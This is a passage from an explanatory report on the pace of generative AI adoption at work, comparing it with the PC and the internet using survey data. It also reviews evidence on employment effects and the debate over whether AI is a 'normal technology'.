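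The later readings come from the same quarterly survey. The figures for use at work are in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series that Bick and colleagues publish on FRED. The measures of hours are from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the latest overall figure is from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

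| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28% | 39% |
| Share of all work hours in which workers used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours that workers say it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Other surveys give different estimates of AI use. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 56% of adults used AI tools and a Pew survey in which 33% had ever used a chatbot. Surveys of AI use at work have also begun to differ on whether it is growing. The Stanford lab reports that one recent survey shows a fall, while those by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues show continued growth.

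### ChatGPT or GPT-2 as the starting point

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses earlier starting dates for generative AI and the PC. It counts generative AI from GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, and the PC from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular home computers went on sale. It keeps 1995 for the internet. The table compares how long each technology took to reach a little under half of workers, using the paper's figures for the PC and the internet.

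| Technology | Share of workers using it | Years since the IBM PC, the commercial internet or ChatGPT | Years since the 1977 PCs, the commercial internet or GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 46% in 1993 | 12 | 16 |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI | 45% in spring 2026 | 3.5 | 7 |

Generative AI spread at work much faster than the PC, whether counted from an early or a late start date. It also spread faster than the internet when both are counted from comparable dates. Esposito and Zhang conclude that it only matched the internet, but they count AI from an early date, the release of GPT-2, and the internet from a late one. GPT-2 was mainly of interest to researchers and programmers, so the closest equivalent for the internet is probably 1989, when companies began selling connections to the public. Counted from then, the internet took 12 years to reach 42% of workers, compared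 with 7 for generative AI. Counted from the later dates, the internet took 6 years and generative AI 3.5.

Generative AI's lead may not last, because adoption can stall. The share of workers who used the internet on the job was 42% in both 2001 and 2003. The surveys also count light and heavy users alike. Many of the workers who used a computer in 1984 were secretaries, who might type on one for much of the day, while someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email once a month counts as a user of generative AI.

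### Many users, few hours

The 6.3% of work hours in the table is about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. Among those who used generative AI in the past week, the average is about six and a half hours. Between the two dates, the number of weekly users grew by 39% and the hours by 54%, so about three-quarters of the growth in hours came from more people using it and the rest from heavier use.

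In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every workday in the past week, according to a Federal Reserve research note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). In a separate survey of business executives that month, 35% said they used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

Workers estimate the time AI saves them by saying how many more hours they would have needed without it. The latest estimate is 2.2% of all work hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. The time saved per hour of AI use has not grown. It was about 23 minutes in late 2024 and 21 in spring 2026, although the models improved greatly in between. These figures are rough because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI.

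*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The survey shows each worker ten important tasks for their occupation and asks which they do and which they use generative AI for. In about four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. But among the people who do any given task, the share using AI for it is never more than 70%, and the St. Louis Fed's summary of the paper says that the share is at least half for fewer than 3% of tasks. People with the same job often differ in whether they use it.

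Experience may be part of the reason. People who have used generative AI longer use it for more tasks, and those whose job includes a task that suits it well are more likely to try it on their other tasks. If people learn as they go, use should deepen even without new users. The evidence for this is indirect, because people who like new tools would also start earlier and use them for more tasks.

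### Software and the business surveys

Generative AI use is probably deepest in software. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in August 2025. Businesses that connect their own programs to Claude used it even more for coding. About 77% of their use consisted of handing over tasks to be completed, compared with about half of ordinary conversations. In Gallup figures quoted in Human Progress' *Organizational AI adoption increases significantly*, 77% of employees who use AI for coding said it had helped their productivity, a share matched only by those who use it for automation.

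If programmers prefer Claude, these numbers overstate coding's share of all AI use. Bick and colleagues found that records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot differed quite a lot in which tasks they showed people using AI for, partly because software that reads a chat usually can't tell what job the user has. But their own survey also found that people in computer occupations were among the heaviest users.

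The Census Bureau surveys firms rather than workers, and its figures are much lower. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services, and by October 2025 the share was 10%. The next month the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to 17%. It reached 24% in October 2026, so about 7 points of the 20-point rise since 2023 came from the new question. The change more than doubled the figure for manufacturers, presumably because they used AI more in their offices than on the production line.

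Another survey, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI in November 2025, when the Census figure was below 20% of firms. Allen thinks the main reason for the gap is that a few large firms employ most people. Firms with at least 50 employees are 5% of all firms but have 73% of the jobs. If all of them and 14% of smaller firms used AI, then 18% of firms would use it, and those firms would employ 77% of workers.

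Firms with 50 or more employees probably do not all tell the Census Bureau that they use AI, so the gap must have other causes too. Allen suggests that businesses may still think the Census question is about substantial use. Senior executives answer the Atlanta survey, and they may feel pressure to say that their firm has adopted AI. Neither survey measures how much of a firm's work AI does.

### Jobs and earnings

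The best evidence that generative AI has so far changed little comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used government records to follow the earnings and hours of workers in occupations that AI was likely to affect. Esposito and Zhang report that the Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours two years after adoption and ruled out any effect larger than 2%.

Other studies have found job losses among young Americans. A 2025 study led by Erik Brynjolfsson found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to employment in less exposed occupations. The fall was mostly in jobs where AI replaces work rather than assists people. Revelio Labs, which tracks online career profiles, used a similar method and put the gap in August 2026 at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for all workers in the most exposed occupations.

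The Danish and American results can both be right. The Danish study followed people who already had jobs, and a firm can stop hiring graduates without cutting the pay or hours of its existing staff. But the American figures may also include effects unrelated to AI. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI. A study of nearly all American job advertisements found 13% fewer for routine roles after ChatGPT and 20% more for analytical, technical and creative ones, which suggests that jobs were changing as well as disappearing.

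Industry totals show no clear effect of AI on employment. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries up to early 2026. At workplaces that existed before ChatGPT, employment fell by 13.6% of its 2019 level. This was a normal rate of closures and cuts, and new workplaces more than made up for the lost jobs. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the fall was 14.7%. The difference of 1.1 points is smaller than its standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be chance.

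In one model of how firms replace labour with AI and later expand, a large efficiency gain that arrived all at once would have cut paid hours by 4.6%, enough to show in payroll figures. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23% before recovering. That drop is too small to detect, so payroll figures can't be used to distinguish a slow effect from none. The recovery depends on the model's assumption that firms eventually sell more and that new products need workers. Studies do find 10–20% more new firms in the industries where AI is most useful for starting a business, but this growth does not yet show in payrolls.

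### The argument that change will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will have large effects, but over decades, as electricity did. In their view, how fast AI models improve does not determine how fast the economy changes, because people have to learn what the tools can do, firms have to reorganise around them, and hospitals, banks and regulators have to test them wherever mistakes are dangerous. In a presentation to the World Bank, Narayanan gave the same timescale and predicted that, for labour, "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

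Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sold software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. A failure like this gives other hospitals good reason to test the next model slowly, however good it is.

Narayanan also pointed out that 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. That range came from the first version of a paper by Bick and colleagues, who later raised it to 1–5% and then to 1–7%. People were therefore using generative AI for a larger share of work hours than he had reason to think, though the share was still small.

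Differences between countries are stronger evidence for his view, because people can use the same AI tools in most rich countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in adoption between the United States and Europe and among European countries. Differences in workers and firms explain part of these gaps, but adoption is also associated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI. If the technology alone determined how fast people adopted it, management should matter much less.

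Radiology is a common example, but it is better evidence about jobs than about the speed of adoption. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

### The argument that AI will spread faster

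Appel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, give three reasons why AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. It runs on computers, phones and networks that already exist, people can use it by typing or speaking, and it keeps improving. Anthropic sells AI, but adoption figures support their account of how widely it has spread. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, although the share of users was probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

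Individuals could start using generative AI quickly because they already had the devices they needed, just as early internet users could use existing telephone lines. Firms still need to reorganise, which is what delayed the gains from electric motors. The economist Anton Korinek, cited by Appel and colleagues, has suggested that AI could shorten this stage too. In the past, skilled workers had to work out how to use a new technology in each business, but AI might now do some of that work itself. For example, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records.

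There is some evidence that people are handing over more of their work to AI. The share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in the eight months to August 2025. But Appel and colleagues also found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right information about the business, and that some firms would first need to do costly work on their data. Much of that information is in employees' heads or in restricted systems, so an AI system can't collect it without the firm's cooperation.

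Some critics object to the comparison itself. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI may spread gradually at first but denies that this makes it similar to past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what they would move to if machines took over mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this argument and still be right about the next ten years, because it concerns what AI may eventually do, not how quickly firms adopt it.

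AI researchers have expected a long delay between AI being able to do work and its widespread use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is not a reliable measure of the delay, because rewording a question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, and many forecasts for AI's abilities have since moved to earlier dates.

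### What to expect by 2029

Executives in seven countries told researchers in mid-2026 that, on balance, only 4% of firms would start using AI over the next three years. American firms had predicted their own adoption well in the first half of 2025, though only six months ahead. If the new forecast is also right, most further growth will have to come from firms using AI more heavily.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that depth of use will rise slowly, and fastest where mistakes do little harm, as in much of software. They think slow change can still be hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that few people foresaw the popularity of AI companions, while the widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. Those who expect faster change would look for a sharp rise in the tasks that firms hand over completely to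 AI, first in software and then in other office work.

The share of work hours in which workers use AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about a year and a half, which fits either view. If it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach 50% in about 30 years. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will reach 50% in about nine years. By spring 2029, however, steady growth would bring it to 11% and the logistic curve to 14%, and later revisions to the survey could hide that difference.

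Time spent using generative AI will also become a less useful measure if workers delegate more to it. An employee who takes five minutes to give a system a task that it then works on alone for three hours would report five minutes in the survey. Time saved should capture more of the change, but workers have to estimate it, and it leaves out work that firms give to AI without involving any employee.
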